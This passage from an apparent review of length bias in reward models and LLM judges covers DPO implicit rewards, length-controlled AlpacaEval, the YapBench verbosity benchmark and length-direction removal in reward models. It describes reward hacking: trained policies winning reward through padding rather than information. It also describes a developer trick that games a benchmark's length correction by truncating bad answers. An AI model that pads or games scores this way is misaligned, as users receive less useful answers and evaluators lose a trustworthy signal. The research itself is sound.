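Averaging stops an answer from winning by collecting many slightly positive terms, but it can also penalise useful additions. For example, adding a true and relevant fact to the 100-token answer in the first row might take 50 tokens whose terms average +0.01. The summed score would rise from 0.20 to 0.25, but the averaged score would drop from 0.10 to 0.083 because the new tokens gained less from training, on average, than those in the original answer.

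Padding can even raise a poor answer's averaged score. If the 100-token answer averaging −0.02 gets 100 filler tokens with terms of zero, its summed score stays at −0.20, but its averaged score improves from −0.10 to −0.05. Dividing by length stops the number of tokens from adding to the score directly, but it does not identify which tokens contain information.

Averaging also changes how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point. A $\beta$ of 5 divided by 100 tokens acts like an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.05, and divided by 250 tokens it acts like 0.02, so longer answers can drift further for the same score. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) similarly objects that this normalisation weakens the effective $\beta$ and makes training maximise the average reward per token instead of the total. Adding it to the paper's own variant of DPO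 significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. LLM judges grade both benchmarks, so if normalisation made the answers shorter, some of the drop could reflect the judges' bias towards longer answers instead of lost information.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, avoid the sum by scoring a solution from a single token, however long the solution is. They object to the implicit reward because its magnitude grows with length, and because wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones. They train the model so that the probability it gives to one special token, immediately after its solution, indicates whether the solution is correct. This training requires problems with checkable answers, which open questions lack. A score from one position can also still depend on length, as it can in a standard reward model, if longer answers are rated higher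 in the training data.

### How much longer DPO makes answers

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* argues that DPO encourages verbosity if winning answers are usually longer than losing ones. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect by training a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, on two public collections of preferences. In the dialogue collection, winning answers averaged 79.6 tokens and losing ones 75.7. In the collection of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

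The models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long, on average, as those in the training pairs, even though the preferred answers in those pairs were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones. Answers were longer with a smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

Park and colleagues then found little or no correlation between the implicit reward and length on the answers in the preference pairs. But length accounted for 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on answers that the trained models wrote. A developer who tested the scorer only on the original pairs would have missed this. The pattern fits the calculation above, in which a tuned model's own tokens tend to add to its score. Park and colleagues did not count facts, so this does not show that the extra length was padding.

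In one of their training runs on the dialogues, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point. Length kept growing afterwards but the win rate did not, even though GPT-4 is known to favour longer answers.

To counter the growth, Park and colleagues changed the loss by adding $\alpha$ times the difference in length between winner and loser to the gap between their scores. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a winner that is 50 tokens longer gets 0.5 added to the gap, which by itself gives it a 62% chance of winning under the formula. Training then raises that answer's probability less. When a shorter answer wins, the added term is negative, so training has to raise its probability more.

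On the dialogues, the run with this correction ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO and answers almost half as long. Strengthening the KL penalty also shortened answers, but at the same average length, the length-corrected models had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on the summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a later variant that changes how the loss counts the tokens of longer answers, and reports output 10% to 40% shorter with better performance. Much of the length DPO adds therefore seems unnecessary for winning comparisons.

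### Using a DPO-trained model as a reward model

Developers can use the implicit reward to label new preference pairs, then train the model on them. If the implicit reward favours longer answers, each round of training may pass that bias on to the next. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, tried this method with Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO. They had the model write 16 answers to each question, labelled the one with the highest implicit reward the winner and the one with the lowest the loser, and ran DPO again.

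Without a correction, the winners averaged 1,031 characters more than the losers. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for every character:

$$r_{\mathrm{LR}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ counts characters. They searched for the value of $\alpha$ that made winners and losers equally long on average. At 0.023, the winners averaged 21 characters less than the losers. They then evaluated the retrained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and one adjusted for length. The results after one round of training on the model's own pairs alone were:

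| Penalty per character | Raw win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.37 | 13.32 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 19.31 | 18.88 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 9.08 | 14.40 | 876 |

Before this round, the model's raw win rate was 10.71% and its adjusted rate 12.69%. Training without a penalty raised the raw rate by nearly 5 points but the adjusted rate by less than 1, so most of the apparent gain was associated with longer answers. The smaller penalty raised both rates substantially. The larger one lowered the raw rate below its starting level, which suggests that the answers lost useful material or that the judge marked down very short answers.

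Chen and colleagues call the corrected pairs "length-unbiased", but making average lengths equal is not the same as giving equally good content equal scores. If the better of two answers usually contains more facts, it should usually be longer, and a penalty that makes the average lengths equal removes some of the credit for those facts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on fixed answers alone cannot establish that such a correction worked.

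On 500 pairs of the model's own answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a standard reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. But Chen and colleagues took these pairs from a set they had built partly by using the implicit reward to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Its scores for the two answers were therefore bound to differ clearly in most pairs, while the other reward models may have given many pairs similar scores.

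Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the implicit reward. They trained it and a standard reward model on the same preferences, then tested both on data from the same source and from others, including WebGPT. The standard reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on data from the same source and in over 90% on data from other sources, where the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. They also used each to label answers for two more rounds of DPO with a small model. The small model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the standard reward model, but only to 11.13% with the implicit reward.

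*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares implicit and standard reward models on new wording and on new subjects, with different results. After training on general chat, the implicit models were usually less accurate than the standard ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better on maths and code. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the standard model was still right every time, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time.

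DPO's implicit reward is sensitive to wording because raising the probability of one word leaves less for the alternatives at that position, including words that would express the same idea. A standard reward model works from an internal representation of the whole answer, which two paraphrases are likely to share. For someone who wants to reward informativeness, this sensitivity is a separate problem from the sum over tokens, because two answers with the same facts and the same length can still get very different implicit rewards.

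## Observations of human choices and released chatbots

Standard reward models and DPO-trained models both learn from people's choices, so a score that rises with length may just reflect people's preferences. Several studies have measured how often people pick the longer of two answers, and a few have also examined why.

### How often people choose the longer answer

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Each pair contained either two human answers or one human answer and one by GPT-3. The experts made 260 judgements of 140 pairs, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question and writing a paragraph to explain each choice. Xu and colleagues also gathered the choices of WebGPT's annotators and of the crowd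 workers in a 2021 study by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer. They then calculated how often people had preferred the longer answer.

| Who chose | Answers compared | Pairs | Longer answer preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Human and GPT-3, or two human | 129 | 68 |
| WebGPT annotators | Human and model | 637 | 52 |
| WebGPT annotators | Two model answers | 1,923 | 57 |
| Crowd workers, 2021 study | Human and model | 419 | 61 |
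| Crowd workers, 2021 study | Two model answers | 370 | 48 |

Three of these figures are clearly above half, but sampling error could explain why the 52% and the 48% differ from half. The experts favoured long answers most, although with only 129 pairs their figure could be off by about 8 points in either direction. History questions may have raised it. The human answers that historians compared with GPT-3's averaged 356 words, the longest in any field, and historians preferred them about three times out of four. But the history questions were also the most complex, so GPT-3 may have lost because it answered them badly.

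The written explanations suggest that content mattered. Xu and colleagues read 50 from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's annotators. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and annotators 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the annotators'. One expert compared two answers about why people go bald on top of the head and chose the one that gave a hormonal and an environmental cause over the one that gave a single theory. Annotators were far more likely than experts to name conciseness or specific detail as decisive. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to follow.

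The experts, who were best able to check the content, chose long answers most often, which suggests that long answers don't win only by looking thorough. However, the two groups judged different questions, and completeness was decisive in only about a quarter of the experts' explanations.

Xu and colleagues also trained two scorers on WebGPT's comparisons. These matched the experts' choices in 67% and 69% of pairs, about as often as a rule that always picks the longer answer. The experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time, so a scorer that captured what they valued could have done better.

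Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that people also tended to prefer the longer conversation in HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired conversations with a chatbot. When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs, both models usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one.

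Saito and colleagues measured length bias with the accuracy gap used in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, taking people's choices as the correct answers. The gap was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's error rate was about 33 percentage points higher when people preferred the shorter text than when they preferred the longer one.

But people's choices are noisy, which can produce a positive value even for a perfect judge. Suppose the longer text is better in 60 of 100 pairs and people choose wrongly in one pair out of five. They then pick the longer text 56 times, 8 of them wrongly, and the shorter text 44 times, 12 of them wrongly. A perfect judge disagrees with 14% of their choices of the longer text and 27% of their choices of the shorter text, which gives a value of 0.13. Reaching 0.328 this way would require noisier choices or more pairs in which the longer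 text is better, so noise probably explains only part of GPT-4's result.

Saito and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers that one small model gave to three creative prompts, such as a request for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. When the answers differed greatly in length, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer one. The researchers had no human choices for comparison, so they acknowledge that the longer answers may have been better.

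*AudioJudge* (2025) tested model judges on pairs of spoken chatbot answers that people had rated as equally good, and every model favoured the longer one. If people favour length somewhat, the longer answer in a tied pair must be slightly worse in other ways, so these models apparently favoured length more than people did. Text judges now vary more. Most of the five that Soumik tested in 2026 preferred longer answers when the extra text was filler, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

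An overall choice between two answers doesn't show how much a reader learned from either. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) reports a more direct approach, in which people rated 2,079 answers for correctness and informativeness. Comparing automatic metrics with these ratings showed that an answer's length and style could bias the metrics. Scoring finer details separately reduced this bias for some metrics.

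### Removing length from a benchmark

AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used, has 805 instructions, and its judge is GPT-4 Turbo, which also wrote the baseline answers. AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length at first because human annotators had a similar bias toward longer answers. But once other developers started competing on the leaderboard, models could gain far more from length than they would with human judges.

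Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in overall strength between model $m$ and baseline $b$. In the second term, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the judge's preference for this model. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. In it, $\gamma_x$ is the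 difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ is how strongly difficulty affects each model.

The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a length term of 0.76 times $\phi$, and one three standard deviations longer has a length term of 0.995 times $\phi$. If the models are otherwise equal and $\phi$ is 0.8, the first answer has a 65% chance of winning and the second a 69% chance. Dubois and colleagues remove the effect of length by setting this second term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities over all instructions. In this example, both chances drop to 50%.

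A developer could exploit the correction by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' short length and predict many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps $\phi$ small, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

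The correction makes the benchmark much less sensitive to instructions about length. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be concise, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. The corrected rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also moved a 2023 version of GPT-4 up 20 places on the leaderboard, while a model trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell 8 places. The biggest drops were among open models trained on preferences, which fits the idea that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward length.

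Dubois and colleagues compared the new ranking with people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

If the improvement is real, GPT-4 Turbo gave length more credit than Arena users did. Arena users may also favor longer answers. Their votes set the ranking that served as the standard, so the comparison can't rule this out, and Dubois and colleagues say that voters may respond to surface features too. Like Chen and colleagues' penalty, the correction can't distinguish added facts from added words, so it removes some of the credit for facts that made longer answers win.

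### Separating information from other qualities

Hu and colleagues tried to identify what makes longer answers win. They assumed that the quality a judge sees in an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ is the sum of its desirability $D$ and its information mass $H$:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

Desirability here means the probability that the judge will accept the answer, regardless of its length. Information mass is measured as conditional entropy, using a method from earlier work on matrix entropy.

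One experiment varied desirability while keeping entropy roughly constant. It used prompts telling GPT-4 to write answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of broad, unrelated details. A GPT-4 judge chose each kind far less often than GPT-4's ordinary answers, while answers GPT-4 was told to make logical won more than half the time. Another experiment asked for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers had higher entropy than ordinary ones and won more often, while concise answers had lower entropy and won less often.

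These experiments suggest that both parts matter, but not that quality is their sum. With a sum, a toxic answer could win by containing enough information, whereas with a product, an answer with no desirability would lose however much information it contained. Both formulas fit the results, because Hu and colleagues did not test whether a large gain in one part can make up for a loss in the other. The additive formula also adds a probability, which can't exceed 1, to an entropy on a different scale, with no specified weight for either.

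Asking for more detail also makes answers longer, so the second experiment can't separate the effect of information from the effect of length. The answers full of unrelated details and the answers repeated three times are better evidence, because both lost to ordinary answers despite similar entropy. GPT-4 clearly did not reward just any extra text. But chatbots more often pad their answers with polite introductions and restatements, which a judge may find harder to recognise as padding than a text repeated three times.

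Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to compare answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each test answer with a reference in the same range. They also asked people which of two answers addressed the question more accurately. The table gives the win rates of GPT-4's answers, in per cent, after three instructions. The third asked for an answer that was detailed, relevant and logical.

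| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary references | GPT-4 judge, ordinary references | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, matched references | GPT-4 judge, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

People chose the concise answers over ordinary references only 10.8% of the time, 39 points below an even split. Matching the references for length reduced this gap to 20 points. It also reduced the detailed answers' lead over an even split from 12 points to 6, and the lead in the last row from 17 to 9. About half of the original gap remained in every row.

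Word count can't explain all of the half that disappeared, because a longer reference usually contains more information too. Length also still affects the half that remained, because a 40-word answer and a 180-word reference both fall into the shortest range.

These results also complicate the case for length control. For each instruction, GPT-4's raw judgements were closer to people's choices than the length-controlled ones. Dubois and colleagues had treated asking for concise or detailed answers as a way to game the benchmark, but people responded to the same kind of change almost as strongly as GPT-4 did. Correcting for length still brings the ranking of different models closer to people's, perhaps because length is a poor guide to quality across models. Within a single model, though, asking for more detail probably adds useful content, and the correction removes the credit for it.

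The same doubt applies to a test of ten reward models in the appendix to Hu and colleagues' paper. Of three kinds of answer, all ten models gave the detailed ones the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but they also say the detailed answers contained more information, and people ranked the three kinds in the same order.

But people don't always want more text. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 gave one answer of several hundred words and another that was much shorter. The GPT-4 judge chose the long answer, while people chose the short one. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites research by Juneja and colleagues, who also found that users often prefer short answers for simple tasks.

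### Excess length in released chatbots

YapBench, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced in January 2026, tests chatbots on simple tasks of this kind. It has 304 prompts that need only a short response: 60 unclear inputs such as "help" or a row of emoji, 126 factual questions and 118 one-line coding tasks. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest response that was correct, clear and sufficient. For an unclear input, this was usually a request for clarification.

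A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters beyond this baseline, or zero if the response is no longer than the baseline:

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

$L$ is the length of the response and $B$ is the length of the baseline. The baseline for "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The sentence "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its excess is 12. The benchmark takes the median excess in each category and averages the three medians, so a few extremely long responses have little effect. It excludes formatting symbols and, where a provider reports it separately, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

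The researchers tested 76 models and model settings. Their ranking includes:

| Rank | Model | Average of medians (characters) | Unclear inputs | Factual questions | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| 30 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| 62 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
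| 76 | GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The model with the least excess text dates from 2023, but newer models are not consistently wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. A correlation this weak could plausibly arise by chance.

Different models were also wordy in different situations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 added little unnecessary text to factual answers and code, but about 200 characters to their responses to unclear inputs. Given only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash listed its meanings in chemistry, baseball and fiction. DeepSeek V3.2 was wordiest on the coding tasks, where it added explanations around a single line of code.

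The measure counts useful facts and filler alike. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 named Alexander Fleming, then explained how Howard Florey and Ernst Chain turned the discovery into a drug. Some readers would be glad to know this, but every character of it counts as excess. The benchmark also doesn't check whether answers are correct, because the researchers considered the questions easy enough for nearly any model. Its results show which chatbots write more than a simple question needs, but not whether a long answer to an open question like "How can I sleep better?" is padded.

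### Other causes of long answers

A long answer from a released chatbot can't be traced to its reward model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-4.5 come from different companies and differ in their training data, example answers and intended uses as well as in any reward model. The same model can also write answers of very different lengths depending on its settings. Turning on reasoning mode raised Qwen-Plus's average excess length on YapBench from 267 to 800 characters, but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's from 426 to 215. If both modes run on the same trained model, its reward model can't explain either difference.

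Developers and users can also change an answer's length through instructions, as the win rates for concise and detailed answers show. YapBench sent its prompts without the standing instructions that companies often add to their products, so the same models may give shorter or longer answers in the companies' own apps. Uncertainty may also make answers longer. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that models were wordier when they were less certain, and that their wordy answers were often less accurate.

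Training data can also change answer length without any change to a reward. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI (2026) compared two groups of models that answer questions about images. One group was trained on a standard public dataset and the other on a version the company had curated for concise, correct answers, with training otherwise the same. At 4 billion parameters, the reported costs and accuracies imply that the model trained on the standard dataset used almost twice as many tokens per answer and was 14 percentage points less accurate. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in this result, and the test questions mostly needed short answers.

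DatologyAI also cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grew about 2.2 times a year for ordinary models and about 5 times a year for reasoning models. This is much faster than YapBench's weak trend suggests, but benchmark questions are often hard enough that long working helps. Users also control some of the growth. DatologyAI says that OpenAI lets users choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and that raising the setting from medium to high increases output by about 60%.

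## Tests of finished reward models on fixed answers

A released chatbot's long answers can have many causes, but researchers can test a reward model by itself by having it score finished answers. In a benchmark, they collect several answers to each question, decide which is best, and count how often the reward model scores that answer highest. In a rewrite test, they change an answer's length while keeping its correctness fixed, and check whether the reward model's choices change. Benchmark answers resemble ordinary ones, but the better answer is often also the longer one, so a reward model can do well partly by scoring longer answers higher. A rewrite test avoids this problem if the rewriting changes little besides length.

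### Benchmarks for long answers

Most benchmarks for reward models use answers of tens to hundreds of tokens. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses answers of at least 200 tokens and often several thousand. It covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and maths. Outside maths, each question has one good answer and three worse ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The five parts contain about 1,580 questions, although the paper gives the total as 1,816.

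Language models supplied the labels for everything except maths. GPT-4o wrote grading criteria for each question and scored the answers against them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the winning answer with each of the three losing answers, and Huang and colleagues kept the question only if the winner beat all three.

In the question-answering part, the winning answers averaged 1,463 tokens, 44% more than the losing answers' 1,013. Even in WebGPT's comparisons, where the difference was only 8%, always choosing the longer answer beat guessing. Huang and colleagues reply that long answers often contain more useful information, so the difference need not reflect a bias. That is plausible, but their labels can't confirm it, because a length bias in GPT-4o and Gemini would produce the same pattern.

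*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses human judgments instead. It has 1,618 questions and 7,323 pairs of answers, in English from Reddit and in Chinese from exam papers. Each question has a reference answer checked by experts. Two annotators picked out the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the more informative and complete one or declared a tie. They ignored irrelevant material, so padding should neither help nor hurt an answer. These judgments come closer to measuring informativeness than an overall preference does.

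The best automatic scorer in the main tests, OpenAI's o1-mini, agreed with these annotators on 60.9% of pairs, compared with 79.9% for three other people with doctorates. In a supplementary test, GPT-5 reached 62.5%. Fan and colleagues also tried a rule based only on length, which agreed with the annotators on 42.7% of the English pairs and 56.9% of the Chinese ones, excluding ties. If the rule chose the longer answer, as such rules usually do, the annotators preferred the shorter English answer about 57% of the time, whereas Xu and colleagues' experts mostly chose the longer one.

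Reversing the rule would make it right for about 57% of the English pairs. Two standard reward models from Skywork, a family of open models, were right for 56.7% and 58.2% of the same pairs, even though Fan and colleagues gave them the reference answer. On these questions, the reward models did almost no better than a word count would, as long as someone knew in advance whether to prefer the longer or the shorter answer.

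The test set in *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 1,500 pairs, of which 500 answer questions from web pages, 500 describe restaurants and 500 summarise news articles. OpenAI's o3 judged each pair on verbosity, invented content, comprehensiveness and, for the web questions, citation of sources. It then gave an overall verdict, and the majority of three such verdicts became the label. People who had studied journalism agreed with the labels on 81% of a sample, and on 77% of the web questions.

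o3's prompt gave more weight to invented content and comprehensiveness than to verbosity. A rambling answer can therefore win by covering more, and the final label doesn't record that it lost on verbosity. When a reward model gets such a pair wrong, the benchmark can't show whether the model failed to reward the extra information or penalized the extra words.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters, appears in all three papers. It scores 93.1% on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark with shorter answers, but does much worse on these questions:

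| Benchmark | Size | Source of labels | Guessing (%) | This Skywork model (%) | Best existing scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form RewardBench, question answering | about 225 sets of four answers | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 55.3 | 87.5 |
| LFQA-E, ties removed | up to 7,323 pairs | People with a reference answer | 50 | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| OpenGenAlign, web questions | 500 pairs | o3 | 50 | 65.0 | 70.0 |

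The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because picking one answer out of four is harder than picking one out of two. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on 33,000 pairs labelled by o3, and it reached 80.2% on the web questions. Part of that gain may come from learning to match o3's labels in particular, since o3 also labelled the test pairs.

### Lengthening correct solutions

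Fein and colleagues used grade-school maths problems for their rewrite test because a correct solution can be short or long. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

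A reward model had to choose between the correct solution and the same incorrect one twice, once with the correct solution written concisely and once with it written verbosely. A reward model unaffected by length should do equally well on both. The last two columns give the results after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise (%) | Verbose (%) | Difference (points) | Concise, corrected (%) | Verbose, corrected (%) |
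|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | +34.2 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | −11.8 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | −13.9 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | −25.0 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | −7.5 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. Its 83.7% score on verbose solutions is not evidence of skill at maths, since always picking the longer text would score even higher. The four newer models usually chose the correct solution, but did so less often when it was lengthened. Fein and colleagues connect this with the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. The developers appear to have overcorrected, at least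 in maths.

The concise and verbose solutions have the same final answer, but their explanations can differ in substance as well as length. Fein and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to add more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context, so a verbose solution might teach a struggling pupil more than the concise one. A reward model that scores the verbose solution lower could therefore be penalizing thoroughness as well as wordiness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct may also have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should mark down. Fein and colleagues describe checking the correct solutions before the rewrite, but not after it.

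The newer models may also have learned to penalise length in maths solutions. Yang and colleagues observed in *LaSeR* that wrong solutions to reasoning problems tend to be longer than correct ones, so a reward model trained on such data could learn to give long solutions lower scores. The same model may have learned to give long answers to open questions higher scores.

Other results in the same paper support this possibility. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench with varied questions, all four newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations mix answers to different questions and don't hold quality fixed. But when Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction, the three Skywork models still slightly favoured longer ones, with correlations of 0.07 to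 0.13, while AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly favoured shorter ones, with a correlation of −0.06. A reward model that penalises long maths solutions can evidently give somewhat higher scores to longer chat answers, so the maths test alone doesn't establish the direction of its bias.

Two of these models also appear in Long-form RewardBench, where the right answer is usually longer. In the question-answering part, Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalised verbose maths solutions least, picked the right answer 85.9% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalised them most, did so 54.0% of the time. Something other than length must account for much of this difference, because AllenAI-Llama-8B did better in the part based on retrieved documents, with 74.5% against 57.7%, even though the right answers there were 55% longer than the wrong ones.

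The effect of extra words depends on what they express. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Even DeBERTa, which strongly favoured verbose solutions, lost 9.4 points. Training a policy on any of these scores would reward it for dropping hedges, although a hedge can be useful information when the answer is uncertain.

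### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. They averaged the points for the verbose solutions, averaged those for the concise solutions, and took the direction from one average to the other as the direction of length. They then removed that component from every new answer:

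$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $h$ is the point for an answer, $p$ is the unit vector in the length direction, and $p \cdot h$ is how far the answer lies along that direction. The scoring layer then computes the reward from $h_{\text{new}}$.

Suppose a long answer lies 10 units along this direction and a short one 4 units, and the scoring layer adds 0.2 points per unit. Length then contributes 2.0 points to the long answer and 0.8 to the short one, and the correction removes the long answer's 1.2-point advantage. If the scoring layer instead subtracts 0.2 points per unit, the correction removes a 1.2-point disadvantage for the long answer. The same procedure can therefore correct a preference for either long or short answers.

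In the maths test, the correction reduced the four newer models' average loss on verbose solutions from about 15 points to 4.5, with almost no change on concise ones. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa's large difference between the two versions nearly vanished, but its accuracy on both was then below 50%, so without its preference for length it had no useful way to judge the solutions.

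A reward model can encode length in more than one direction of its internal activations. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell verbose from concise solutions using these activations, then removed the direction it used and trained it again. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the classifier's performance dropped from near-perfect to chance. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it remained well above chance, so other directions still carried information about length.

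On RewardBench 2, the correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the largest loss was 2.2 points. Fein and colleagues had allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is generous, since the five best models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. DeBERTa's correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.37 to 0.44 because a correction learned from maths raised its scores for long answers of every kind.

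That rise could be an improvement or a new bias, depending on whether the longer answers contained more information, and RewardBench 2 doesn't separate the two. For open-ended instructions, Fein and colleagues calculated a new direction from the longest and shortest chat answers, and removing it also weakened the link between score and length in best-of-N sampling. But the longest chat answers probably contain more information as well as more words, so removing this direction risks removing credit for both, as Chen and colleagues' penalty per character does.

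### From fixed answers to a policy in training

Comparing a reward model's scores at two lengths doesn't show which length it scores highest. For example, a model's score for a correct solution might rise until about 250 words and then fall. It could score a 477-word version lower than a 171-word one, as the newer models did. A developer might conclude that training on this score would shorten answers, but a policy that started at 171 words could gain reward by adding nearly 80 words.

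The size of a bias in a test doesn't determine how much the bias will affect training either. A policy is only rewarded for answers it generates, so if an SFT model almost never writes 477-word answers, the scores of such answers may not affect its training for a long time. Training may first raise the model's score in an easier way, perhaps by making its tone more confident.

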